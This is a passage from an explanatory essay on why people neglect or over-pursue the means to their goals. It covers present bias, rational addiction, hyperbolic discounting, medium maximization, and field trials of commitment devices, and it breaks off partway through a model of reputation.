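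Present bias can also explain most of the other findings. It predicts that people will choose a goal for its later benefits and then abandon it if it is unpleasant. People who are unaware of their bias will also expect the goal's importance to keep them going, because they don't foresee how little it will influence them when it is time to act. Explaining why the audiobook effect faded requires only one more assumption, that people lost interest in the novels.

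Present bias is a weaker explanation for why importance did not predict success. With a β of 0.75, a later benefit should still count for three quarters as much as an immediate one. If a point on the importance scale meant as much as a point on the enjoyment scale, importance should have predicted success in April with a strength of about 0.11, after allowing for its narrower range. The actual figure was −0.05. But nobody knows whether the two scales are comparable, and the gap could exist because everyone had already chosen their goal.

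Some studies of food are harder to explain by present bias, because people ate less when they heard about a later benefit. Fishbach and Woolley report that children aged three to five ate fewer carrots after an adult told them that carrots would help them read or count. In a college cafeteria, people ate almost 30 percent less of a dish labelled "Healthy Choice Turnips" than of the same dish labelled "Herb 'n' Honey Balsamic Glazed Turnips". Fishbach and Woolley think this happens because an added purpose weakens the link between food and pleasure.

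A present-biased person may give a later benefit very little weight, but the benefit should never make the food less appealing. However, the labels may have changed how people expected the food to taste. If "healthy" made them expect bland turnips and "honey" made them expect sweet ones, a present-biased diner would have made the same choice.

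## The case against a general neglect of means

A woman who wants to be healthy but rarely exercises may already do as much for her health as it is worth to her, without being biased, mistaken or unmotivated. In some economic models, people let their health decline or smoke for decades as part of a consistent plan. Psychologists have also found people who do too much for a means, earning chocolate they can't eat or saving money they would rather enjoy. Both kinds of work cast doubt on the idea that people generally neglect the means to their ends.

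### Health as capital

Grossman (1972), in *On the Concept of Health Capital and the Demand for Health*, treats health as a stock that wears out, rather like a house. A person inherits some health, loses part of it every year, and can add to it by exercising, eating well or seeing a doctor. In return, the stock gives her healthy time. In simplified notation,

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ − dHₜ + Iₜ

where Hₜ is her health in year t, d is the share that wears out in a year, and Iₜ is what she adds.

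She adds to her health only while another unit is worth the yearly cost of keeping it. That cost is the interest she could have earned on the money and time she put in, plus the loss from wear. Suppose the interest rate is 3 percent. At thirty, when 2 percent of her health wears out each year, keeping a unit costs 5 percent of what it took to produce. At seventy, when 12 percent wears out, it costs 15 percent. Health is then three times as expensive to keep, so it makes sense for her to settle for less of it.

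If she lets her health fall from 100 units to 50, she has to replace 6 units a year at seventy, compared with 2 at thirty. She is less healthy but does more for her health than before, so someone who saw only her decline might wrongly accuse her of neglect. In *The Human Capital Model of the Demand for Health*, Grossman calls it an important result that, under certain conditions, a higher cost of health leads people to want less health and yet to use more medical care and other means to it.

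The model also predicts that people on high wages will rely more on medical goods and less on their own time, as Healthcare Economist explains. A lawyer who takes pills for her blood pressure instead of running may simply have chosen the cheaper means. If education makes people better at producing health, for instance by helping them follow a treatment correctly, the model predicts that educated people will want more health.

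Nobody in this model regrets a choice. A woman of seventy may be sorry that her joints have worn out, but with the same information she would make the same choices again. She also has no reason to pay anyone to make her exercise, because she already exercises as much as she wants to. Both conclusions follow from the assumptions that she knows what good health requires and what benefits it brings, and that her later preferences agree with her earlier plan.

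But the model can fit almost any amount of exercise if one assumes that a person's time is valuable enough. It also can't explain the gym members in New England who overpaid for their visits, because they could have had the same visits for less no matter how little they cared about their health.

### Planned addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) apply similar reasoning to smoking, drinking and heroin. They count a person as addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. They call him rational if he has stable preferences and follows a consistent plan that takes the future into account.

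In their model, a smoker's wellbeing depends on how much he smokes today and on a stock of past smoking, which grows with each cigarette and fades over time. A larger stock makes him worse off but makes the next cigarette more attractive. He weighs that attraction against the cigarette's full price, which includes the harm it will do him later. If a packet costs $8 and he values the later harm at $6, the full price is $14. He gets hooked only if past smoking raises the appeal of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

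Strong addictions have a tipping point, say at a stock of 20. Below that, a man smokes too little to replace what fades and his habit dies out, while above it the habit grows until it settles at a high level. If a divorce pushes his stock from 10 to 30, he will go on smoking after the distress has passed. Becker and Murphy use this to answer the objection that real addicts are miserable. They argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that in the model they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them.

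The model explains several other things that look irrational:

- *Stopping abruptly.* Smoking today and smoking tomorrow make each other more attractive, so once a heavy smoker plans to smoke little in future, he has little reason to smoke now. He accepts a large loss in the short term for a larger gain later.
- *Binges.* Eating builds up both appetite and weight, but appetite builds up and fades faster. A person eats more and more until her weight makes her cut back, her appetite then falls, and she starts again when she is thin enough.
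- *Good habits.* Jogging and religion can be addictive in the same way, except that their later effects are benefits. Becker and Murphy expect joggers to care more than most people about the future, and drug addicts less.

Some rival theories describe an addict as two selves fighting for control, one of whom joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. In Becker and Murphy's theory, an addict has a single plan that he still agrees with later, so a restriction could only get in his way. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, such a smoker will stop when he finds a method that makes the long-term benefits exceed the short-term pain, and his failed attempts are part of the search.

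This reply makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any failure to quit could be part of a search. But Becker and Murphy offer evidence that smokers look ahead. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person fell by 34 percent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst harm was decades away for them.

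These figures are good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future altogether, but much weaker evidence against present bias. The present-biased smoker who counted 20 lost minutes as 15 would also have stopped if she had valued a cigarette at only 12 minutes of life.

Studies of prices have the same problem. The theory predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they expect cigarettes to become more expensive, because smoking now will make them want more later. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) tested the model and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* showed that earlier results in the theory's favour were very fragile. It devised a better test, using tax rises that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect, and found strong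 evidence that people smoked less before the rises took effect. But a present-biased smoker who foresees next month's craving and next month's price would also cut down. To distinguish this smoker from Becker and Murphy's, one has to look for regret or a wish for restrictions on one's own smoking, since Becker and Murphy's smoker would have neither.

### Benefits that may never come

A person may also do little for a later benefit because she doubts that she will ever get it. Someone who owes her money may go bankrupt, or she may die before she can enjoy her pension. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that such doubts can produce exactly the hyperbolic discounting that many economists consider irrational. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains the argument.

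Suppose first that the risk of losing the benefit is known and constant, at a rate of λ per day. The chance that the benefit is still available after t days is then e^(−λt). A person who doesn't mind waiting as such should multiply the benefit by this chance, which amounts to discounting at a constant rate.

Usually, though, she doesn't know λ. Sozou supposed that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks seem likelier to her than high ones:

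p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

To find the chance that the benefit survives for t days, she averages e^(−λt) over all the risks she thinks possible:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This curve is Ainslie's hyperbola. It flattens because a benefit that has survived for a long time is probably safe. Said points out that a promise still standing after 80 months will probably stand after 100.

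This doesn't make it reasonable to plan a run and then skip it, because the person learns as she waits. If the benefit has survived for t days, she should lower her estimate of the daily risk from k to k/(1 + kt). The table uses the earlier choice between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 five days later, with k = 0.2, to compare someone who learns in this way with someone who applies the same hyperbola afresh every day.

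| Days until the smaller reward | Same hyperbola every day: 60 / 100 | Learning from survival: 60 / 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 / 25 | 20 / 25 |
| 2.5 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 62.5 |
| 0 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 75 |

The person who learns always values the larger reward 1.25 times as much as the smaller one, so she never changes her mind. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proves more generally that, whatever form the risk takes, someone who updates her beliefs correctly will stick to her plans if and only if her underlying discount rate for later benefits is constant.

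Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal. Someone who planned to do an unpleasant job on 1 April should be even more determined to do it when the day arrives, since the job has not gone away. In the table, the larger reward's lead grows from 5 to 15.

Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". Researchers sometimes mean that a person is more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones, and sometimes that she changes her mind about a single choice as it gets closer. Sozou's argument explains only the first pattern. Halevy knew of no experiment on diminishing impatience that had tested the same people again later, so doubt about whether they would be paid could explain much of that evidence. But such doubt can't explain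 why the employees in Amsterdam chose fruit and then, a week later, took chocolate.

Uncertainty about the risk of losing a very distant benefit is also a poor excuse for neglecting it. If a person knows that she has a 5 percent yearly risk of losing a benefit that is forty years away, she should give it about 14 percent of its full weight. If 5 percent is only the average of the risks she thinks possible, Sozou's formula gives it 33 percent. So not knowing the risk is a reason to do more for her old age.

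Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation that does produce reversals. They imagine a bird that can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries will probably ripen soon, and the more nourishing blackberries later, but either might ripen early. At first the bird does best to watch the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of early ripening shrinks, which matters more for the blackberries because they are more nourishing. Eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries.

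Evolution could have given animals and people urges that suit such situations. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes a simulation in which organisms chose between a reliable early reward and a larger, less reliable later one over thousands of generations. The later reward often had to be several times as large as the early one, and sometimes as much as 20 times, before the population came to choose it. But an urge that served foragers well can mislead someone who knows when her pension will arrive. These explanations suggest where impatience comes from, without showing that it serves a modern person's ends.

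### Working for points

If people put too little effort into every means, they wouldn't work for rewards they can't use. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied what happens when a *medium*, something worthless in itself, comes between effort and reward. Points and money are examples. People receive them immediately for their work and value them for what they can get in exchange.

In one of the experiments described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or work for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. Someone who prefers vanilla should do the shorter job. For other students, the shorter job earned 60 points, which could be exchanged for the vanilla, and the longer one earned 100, which could be exchanged for the pistachio. More students chose the longer job when it earned points, even though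 most people preferred vanilla.

The points made the extra minute look worthwhile. The shorter job earns 10 points a minute and the longer one about 14, but points are worth only what they buy. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they found two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a person is sure to get her points but can spend them only on lottery tickets. It can also hide diminishing returns, as when points rise steadily but what they buy improves less and less.

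This is a mistake about what a means is worth, like the saver's mistake about compound growth, but this one makes people do too much. The stakes were only a minute's work and some ice cream, so the experiment doesn't show how much people lose this way in ordinary life. But it shows the cause unusually clearly, because the work and the ice cream were the same with and without the points.

People also go on earning when they already have enough. This is hard to prove outside a laboratory, since a rich man who works late may love his job, fear poverty or want to leave money to his children. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* describes a 2013 experiment that Hsee and colleagues designed to remove such reasons. In the first phase, people sat at a computer listening to music and could earn chocolates by interrupting it with an unpleasant noise. In the second, they could eat the chocolates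 they had earned but couldn't take any home.

People who could earn chocolates quickly still earned more than they could eat, so they put up with some of the noise for nothing. Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. The experiment lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show that people overwork for forty years. People new to the task may also earn a few spare chocolates in case they get hungrier than they expect, but misjudging their appetite should make them earn too little about as often as too much.

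### Saving money instead of enjoying it

Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, argue that many people find it hard to spend money on luxuries, even when they can afford them and think they should, because paying a bill or saving seems more responsible each time. If such people know this about themselves, they should be willing to give up money to make sure they enjoy themselves.

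Kivetz and Simonson tested this on travellers waiting at an airport. In one study, 201 people imagined winning a lottery and chose between two prizes:

| Choice | Share choosing the first prize |
|---|---|
| $70 massage or facial, or $80 in cash | 25% |
| $70 of groceries, or $80 in cash | 9% |
| $70 of groceries, or $70 massage or facial | 63% |

Anyone who takes the cash can buy the massage and have $10 left. Carelessness might lead some people to choose the massage over the cash, but it should lead just as many to choose groceries over the cash. Most people even preferred the groceries to the massage when they compared the two directly. The most likely explanation is that some people gave up $10 to keep themselves from spending the prize on something sensible.

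In another study, 247 women chose between an $80 spa treatment and $85 in cash. About half were entering a real lottery, and of those, 18 percent chose the spa when the draw was a week away and 36 percent when it was fourteen weeks away. Unlike the employees in Amsterdam, these women were more indulgent about the distant prize. However, different women made the near and distant choices, so the study doesn't show anyone changing her mind. Among women making hypothetical choices, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

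Kivetz and Simonson also asked the women making hypothetical choices to explain them. Of the 40 who chose the spa, 83 percent said it would make them enjoy the prize, or that they would have spent the cash on necessities. One wrote, "If I took the cash, it would end up going into the rent." None said she was afraid of wasting the money on something frivolous. In a further study, 24 percent of people preferred a $1,300 cruise to $1,300 in cash if they first had to predict what they would do with each prize, compared with 14 percent of those who did not.

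Still, most people took the cash in each of these direct choices. Kivetz and Simonson accept that plenty of people easily overspend on luxuries, and that one person can indulge too much in some things and too little in others. Their results show that a minority of people put too much into useful things by their own standards, but not that this is more common than putting in too little.

Research on regret offers some further support. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *When Virtue Is a Vice*, report that people soon stop regretting most of their indulgences, while passing up an indulgence can cause strong regret later. *Repenting Hyperopia* calls this excessive farsightedness *hyperopia*, the medical word for long-sightedness. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* reports two field experiments, one at a shopping mall and one at Thanksgiving, in which shoppers who thought about their long-term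 regrets bought more pleasurable things and fewer practical ones.

But people aren't always right about the past. A woman of fifty who wishes she had taken more holidays at twenty-five may take for granted the flat that her savings paid for. Her regret is good evidence that she undervalued holidays only if she also remembers what she would have had to give up.

### Means that outlive their purpose

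Yudkowsky doubts that individuals often forget what their plans are for. The person in his example who wanted chocolate won't keep opening and closing her car door once she knows the shop has none. In *Lost Purposes*, he argues that people lose sight of a plan's purpose mainly in large organisations. A company might pay an employee for every car door he opens, because it can count doors, and he need not care whether anyone gets chocolate.

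Yudkowsky's examples include a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making many tiny shoes, and another that reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. The officials above them didn't check closely, because they also wanted to report success. American schools are a less extreme case. He cites a survey in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80 percent of primary-school teachers spent less than an hour a week on science, and 16 percent spent none. He blames the mandatory tests that came with laws such as the No Child Left Behind Act.

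He explains this by the incentives of the people involved. Politicians need to look busy before the next election, officials need progress they can measure this year, and publishers need textbooks that cover more subjects than their rivals'. The children would benefit from learning science, but they can't vote or sit on the committees. Each extra step between an action and its purpose makes it easier to lose sight of the purpose.

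These are anecdotes, and Yudkowsky admits that he can't find the source for one of his figures about testing. They also differ from the chocolate experiment, because the manager who makes tiny shoes isn't mistaken about his own ends. He wants to meet his quota and does. Meeting it no longer serves the factory's purpose, but nobody there needs to be confused for this to happen. Similarly, a student who takes a pointless course to get a degree that will lead to a good job isn't mistaken about her ends.

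Yudkowsky probably gives individuals too much credit, though. The people earning chocolates had no boss, and only one step separated the noise from the chocolate. Allport's factory workers kept up their faster pace after the incentive ended. People may notice quickly when a means stops working, as when the shop has no chocolate, but not when they already have enough of what it brings.

### The marker hypothesis

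People therefore seem to pursue some means too little and others too much. One possible reason is that some means come with a *marker*, a sign of progress that people can see and count straight away. Workers can see their pay, students their grades and factory managers their output, but a runner can't see what today's run does for her health at seventy. The hypothesis is that people tend to over-pursue means that have markers and neglect means whose signs of progress are slow and vague.

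The points experiment supports this best, because adding a marker changed what people chose without changing what they got. The chocolates also fit, because people could count them as they earned them. The travellers who feared spending their prize on rent fit less well, because they may have favoured necessities out of guilt, which doesn't depend on counting.

Some familiar facts also count against the hypothesis. A savings balance is as easy to count as a wage, yet Stango and Zinman found that households who underestimated compound growth saved less than similar ones. People can weigh themselves every morning and still overeat. A defender could reply that these markers move too slowly to feel like rewards, or that cake offers a stronger reward than the scales. But if only markers that motivate people count as real markers, the hypothesis can't be wrong. To test it, researchers would have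 to decide in advance what counts as a marker.

None of these studies tested the hypothesis as a whole, but an experiment like the one with chocolates could. Researchers would give everyone the same work for the same benefit, but show only half of them a running count of what they had earned. They would also vary how long people waited for the benefit, because means with vague signs of progress usually also bring their benefits late, so present bias alone could explain why people neglect them. Before starting, each person would say how much work she thought the benefit was worth.

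If the hypothesis is right, then however long the wait, people who see the count should do more than they thought worthwhile, and people who don't see it should do less. The hypothesis is wrong if only the wait matters, or if people without a count overwork just as much as people with one.

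## Whether people want to be held to their goals

A *commitment device* is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. For example, a woman might hand a friend $50 and tell him to keep it unless she runs three times this week. Commitment devices can help people keep to their goals. Seeing who wants one also helps test explanations of why people neglect their goals, because those explanations lead to different predictions about who will.

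The sophisticated present-biased runner should want to be held to her goal. The evening before, a run is worth 0.75 to her, but she knows she will stay at home, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.75 for an arrangement that forces her to go. The consistent planners in Grossman's and in Becker and Murphy's models have nothing to gain from such an arrangement. Neither does a woman who underestimates how much running benefits her, since she never planned to run.

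The test is worse at distinguishing present bias from a lack of urges. Someone who wants to be fit but never feels like running might also welcome a penalty, because the thought of losing $50 could make her want to run when the thought of her health doesn't. People who are confused about an offer might also accept almost anything.

Many arrangements that restrict people's choices also have other benefits. A pension plan, for example, may lock money away but also save tax. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) counts only pure restrictions as commitment, and finds that the market offers very little of it that behavioural economists or their students didn't help to set up. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

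### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that they could not draw on until a date or a savings target of their choice. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so its only added benefit was the lock. Even so, 202 clients (28 percent) opened one.

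After a year, the savings of people who received the offer had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. That difference equaled 81 percent of what clients had held at the start. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, they saved an average of about 1,450 pesos more each. The amount varied widely among them, because half never made another deposit after the first.

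Ashraf and colleagues had also asked people whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or more in a month, and whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or more in seven. About 27 percent were more patient in the second choice. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account, as the theory of present bias predicts. The effect for men was similar but could have been due to chance.

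Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who opened an account. That is a problem for the theory, since people enjoy ice cream as soon as they get it and should show more present bias about it than about money. Someone may also want a locked account to keep money from a spouse, which has nothing to do with self-control.

Some smokers in the Philippines accepted a harsher arrangement. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months, after which they would take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 percent signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no one had a deposit left to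 lose.

If the offer had no effect on smokers who didn't sign up, an effect of 3 points across the whole group means an average effect of about 27 points among those who did. About a third of those who signed up passed, so on this assumption most of those who passed would have kept smoking without the offer. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

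Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2015), studied workers at a large American company. Paying them for four weeks to use the company gym had only a small lasting effect. Some workers could then sign a contract staking their own money on not going fourteen days without a visit. The behaviour of those offered the contract changed significantly, and the change was still detectable several years later. But only about 12 percent of them signed, with an average stake of $58. Either the contract had a very large effect on those few, or the offer itself encouraged some of the others.

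### Penalties that are too small

A contract can also leave a person worse off. Suppose the runner is only partly naive, with a β of 0.75 that she believes is 0.85. She expects tomorrow's health benefit of 8 to feel like 6.8, just short of the effort of 7, so she chooses a penalty of 0.5, thinking it will be enough to make her run. The next day the benefit feels like 6, so running is worth −1, while staying at home and paying the penalty is worth −0.5. She stays at home and loses the money as well as the benefit of the run.

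A completely naive person would have seen no need for a contract, and a sophisticated one would have chosen a penalty above 1. The people most at risk are those who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found signs of this among 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Half could open an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two, with a penalty they chose themselves for not keeping to the plan. A quarter could open a locked account like the earlier one, and the rest were a control group. By the goal date each person had set, an average of 130 days later, the offer of the regular-deposit account had raised bank savings by 429 pesos and the offer of the locked account by 148.

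Yet 55 percent of those who opened the account with regular deposits broke their plan and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of these failures came right after the first deposit. Incomes in these areas are uncertain, so bad luck could explain some of the failures. But lost jobs and ill children should have stopped people at all stages of their plans, and most people either gave up at once or finished.

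John also estimated how well people understood their own present bias, by combining a measure of that bias with their reports of how much temptation they felt. Among people with the same level of present bias, those who understood it better were *less* likely to open the account with regular deposits. Those who did open one chose larger penalties and were less likely to fail. This fits the idea that some people didn't open the account because they realised the penalty wouldn't be enough to keep them making deposits.

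John also collected figures from other trials. The trials use different measures of keeping to a commitment, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Share who accepted | What counts as keeping to it | Share of those who kept to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, locked savings | 28% | Any deposit after the first | 50% |
| Giné and colleagues, smoking | 11% | Passing the test at six months | 34% |
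| Royer and colleagues, gym | 12% | Never missing fourteen days | 63% |
| John, regular deposits | 27% | Completing the plan | 45% |
| John, locked savings | 42% | Any deposit after the first | 21% |

Someone who fails may still have gained from trying. A smoker who smokes half as much for six months and then fails the test loses her deposit, but her lungs have benefited somewhat.

Workers in India had a much higher success rate in a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan. They could choose a daily output target and accept half the usual rate of pay if they missed it, and they met their targets 97 percent of the time. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* suggests that they set modest targets to stop themselves going home early, rather than to achieve more. Commitment may work better for maintaining a standard than for reaching a new one.

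### Contracts to exercise less

All these trials offered people contracts to do more of something good. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), an experiment with 1,248 gym members, Carrera, Royer, Stehr, Sydnor and Taubinsky tested whether signing such a contract shows that a person knows she has a self-control problem. Three of these researchers had run the earlier trial at the company gym.

Carrera and colleagues offered people a choice between money with no conditions and the same amount paid only if they went to the gym often enough. The condition could only lose them money, so choosing it looks like a wish for commitment. Many people chose it, and the contracts significantly increased how often they went. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if a person went to the gym *less* often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go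 less.

It is hard to see why one person would want penalties both for going to the gym too rarely and for going too often, though someone who is injured or neglects her work for the gym might sensibly want to exercise less. Many people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, or accepted them because an experimenter seemed to be recommending them. Even those who accepted only the contract to go more may not all have understood it, since a confused person may accept one offer and refuse the next.

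Two further results suggest that the wish for commitment doesn't come mainly from self-knowledge. People who accepted contracts were hardly more present-biased, or more aware of their bias, than people who refused. And when the researchers gave some people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for contracts fell rather than rose.

Part of the problem is that the form of the question makes even random mistakes look like demand for commitment. A consistent person should turn down every pure commitment, so she can only err by accepting one. These errors therefore don't cancel out across a large group.

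Carrera and colleagues prefer to ask how much people would pay to receive an ordinary bonus for each gym visit. Suppose a woman expects to go ten times next month without a bonus and twelve times with a bonus of $5 a visit, which would earn her $60. If she is consistent, the bonus is worth about $55 to her: $50 for the ten visits she would have made anyway, and about $5 for the two extra visits, because the other $5 makes up for the trouble of going. If she would pay $65 for the bonus, the extra $10 is what she would pay for something to make her go.

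People make mistakes about this question too, but their answers can be too low as easily as too high, so the errors tend to average out. The measure also doesn't require anyone to risk a penalty. Comparing her forecast of twelve visits with her actual number of visits shows how much of her bias she foresees.

Using these measures, Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts made people worse off overall, even though they exercised more. A simple payment per visit could have produced the same increase with less harm to them.

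The results show that the share of people who sign up for commitment is a poor measure of how many want it for good reasons, though some people may. This weakens the earlier trials as evidence of self-knowledge. Ashraf and colleagues' evidence is somewhat stronger because they linked the choice to a separate measure of present bias, but nobody offered their clients an account designed to make them save less.

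People may want to commit to a harder option to increase their motivation for it, rather than because they expect their willpower to fail. In the laboratory experiments of *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people often gave up the option of an easier, smaller reward in advance, and the pattern of their choices fitted the first explanation better than the second.

### Why present-biased people might refuse

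Low demand for commitment doesn't show that people are consistent, either. Laibson illustrates this with a household chore. On any given day, doing the chore would cost a person between $0 and $40 worth of time and trouble, with every amount equally likely, and she learns the amount only that morning. Each day she delays costs her another $5. She is fully sophisticated, with a β of 0.7.

If she binds herself to do the chore on the first day, it will cost her $20 on average. If she stays free, Laibson's formula implies that she will wait until the chore costs less than about $14.70, and that the chore and the delays together will cost her about $16 on average. So she is right to refuse even a free contract. Someone without present bias would follow a slightly stricter rule and pay $15 on average, so her bias costs her only about a dollar.

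Commitment is more attractive when the chore costs the same every day. If it always costs $20, procrastination adds about $3.60 to her expected total cost, which a free contract would save her. But Laibson guesses that setting up a contract would cost about $5 in fees and hassle.

Suppose she also thinks her β is 0.85. She expects that tomorrow, waiting one more day will feel like a cost of 0.85 × $25 = $21.25. That is more than $20, so she expects to do the chore then and sees no need for a contract. But when tomorrow comes, waiting feels like a cost of only 0.7 × $25 = $17.50, which is less than $20, so she waits.

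These figures concern a single kind of task, and Laibson leaves open how many realistic cases would make commitment valuable. Some people do pay for commitment. John's review includes a trial by Frank Schilbach in India, in which people could choose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. 49 percent chose them when the choice was free, and 32 percent did when it cost them money.

People may also get commitment without asking for it. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson argues that people choose organisations whose members tend to do well, and that these organisations supply the restrictions. For example, an employee who joins a successful firm may get deadlines and a supervisor along with her salary. She can benefit from them without knowing that she has a self-control problem.

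### Personal rules

Many people keep resolutions without staking any money. Ainslie argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that they do so by adopting *personal rules*, under which they treat today's choice as a precedent for a series of similar choices.

For the runner with a β of 0.75, today's run is worth −1 and each later run +0.75. Suppose she expects to repeat today's choice on the next two days. The three runs together are worth −1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = +0.5, so she runs. With only one later run, the total would be −0.25, and she would still stay at home.

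This *bundling* of choices also works with Ainslie's own curve. An immediate reward of 60 beats a reward of 100 five days away, which is worth only 50 now. If the same choice comes up every ten days, and today's choice also settles the next three, the four larger rewards are together worth more now than the four smaller ones, about 104 to 101.

One objection, which Michael Bratman has pressed against Ainslie, is that today's run doesn't cause tomorrow's. She will be free to choose again tomorrow, when the effort will still be 7 and the benefit will still feel like 6. Running today might be good evidence that she is the kind of person who will run tomorrow, but it makes no sense to do something unpleasant merely to get good news about oneself.

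Ainslie replies that the link is causal because it runs through her expectations. Tomorrow she will again need to believe that later runs depend on her choice, and she will judge this by her record. Running today will give her reason to trust the rule, while skipping will make her trust it less. Once she expects to break the rule anyway, tomorrow's run no longer protects later runs and is worth −1 again. Ainslie compares this to repeated bargaining between people who each cooperate only as long as cooperation seems likely to continue.

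The reply works only if her confidence is that fragile. A woman who has run every day for ten years can skip a day without losing much confidence, which gives her an excuse to skip today. A fixed end date is also a problem. If she plans to stop running for good on 30 June, skipping that day puts no later runs at risk, so she can predict that she will skip it. Skipping on 29 June then puts no later runs at risk either, and so on back to today. Personal rules therefore suit open-ended goals better than goals with an end date.

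Ainslie acknowledges that these rules have other drawbacks. Since a lapse damages the rule, a person has a motive to explain the lapse away, for instance by deciding that rainy days never counted. If she can't, she may give up altogether. Someone who protects a rule too carefully can also become rigid, and go for a run with a fever because she is afraid of setting a precedent.

### Keeping a resolution without reopening it

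Bratman himself defends resolutions differently, arguing in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are useful because they settle questions. People have little time to think and need to coordinate what they do from one day to the next, so they would achieve much less if they worked everything out again each morning. It therefore makes sense to keep most plans unless something relevant has changed.

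This explains why the runner needn't reconsider every morning, but not why she should go if she does reconsider and prefers to stay in bed. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman suggests asking how she will feel afterwards. If she would be glad she kept to her plan and would regret abandoning it, she has a reason to keep to it even though she would now rather not.

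Bratman's test doesn't support every plan. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him ill for a day. The man gets the money for the intention alone, before he has to drink anything. Once paid, he would only regret drinking the toxin, so the test gives him no reason to drink it.

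Richard Holton puts more weight on not reconsidering. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a *resolution* as an intention a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. In his view, a person is weak-willed if she gives up a resolution too readily. Temptation often changes what people believe as well as what they want, so a runner who lies in bed reconsidering her morning run may sincerely conclude that rest would do her more good. If she reconsiders then, she makes the decision when her judgement is least reliable.

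Critics object that this is mere stubbornness, since making a bad decision doesn't turn it into a good one. If she would conclude, on thinking it over, that she ought to stay in bed, it seems irrational to get up just because she decided to last night.

Holton answers by distinguishing refusing to change one's mind from declining to reopen a question. A woman who gets up without reconsidering doesn't act against her present judgement, because she hasn't formed a new one. Her habit of leaving resolutions alone has to be rational, and it can be if she generally does better with it than without it. Tiredness at six in the morning gives her no reason to reconsider, because she made the resolution to withstand exactly that. But the habit should have limits. A sharp pain in the knee is a reason to reconsider, and ignoring it would be stubborn.

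This answer is convincing for someone who made a sensible resolution and can tell the two cases apart, but weaker for people who resolve to do too much. The travellers who feared they would spend a prize on rent might keep a resolution never to waste money and feel pleased the next day, yet regret it years later. Bratman's test would give a different result at each of those times, and a habit of not reconsidering would keep them from noticing.

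## Reputation as a delayed benefit

A good reputation is an unusual means because its value lies in other people's memory. Someone who breaks a promise to another person can't decide for herself how much it matters, as she could if she broke a resolution. Other people decide, and they may remember it for years. Breaking a promise usually brings an immediate and certain gain, while the loss comes later, if at all, and is spread thinly over many dealings. People might therefore be expected to neglect their reputations.

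### What a broken promise costs

Suppose a builder does one job after another for the same landlord. If he uses the good materials he promised, each job is worth 3 to him. If he secretly uses cheap ones, that job is worth 5. But once the landlord finds out, she checks every invoice and pays him so little that each later job is worth only 1.

His discount factor δ here covers the step from one job to the next. It reflects both his patience and the chance that there will be a next job. His present bias β, as before, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. If he is always honest, he values his prospects today at

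3 + β(3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + …) = 3 + 3βδ/(1 − δ)

If he cheats today and the landlord finds out before the next job, he values them at

5 + β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 5 + βδ/(1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

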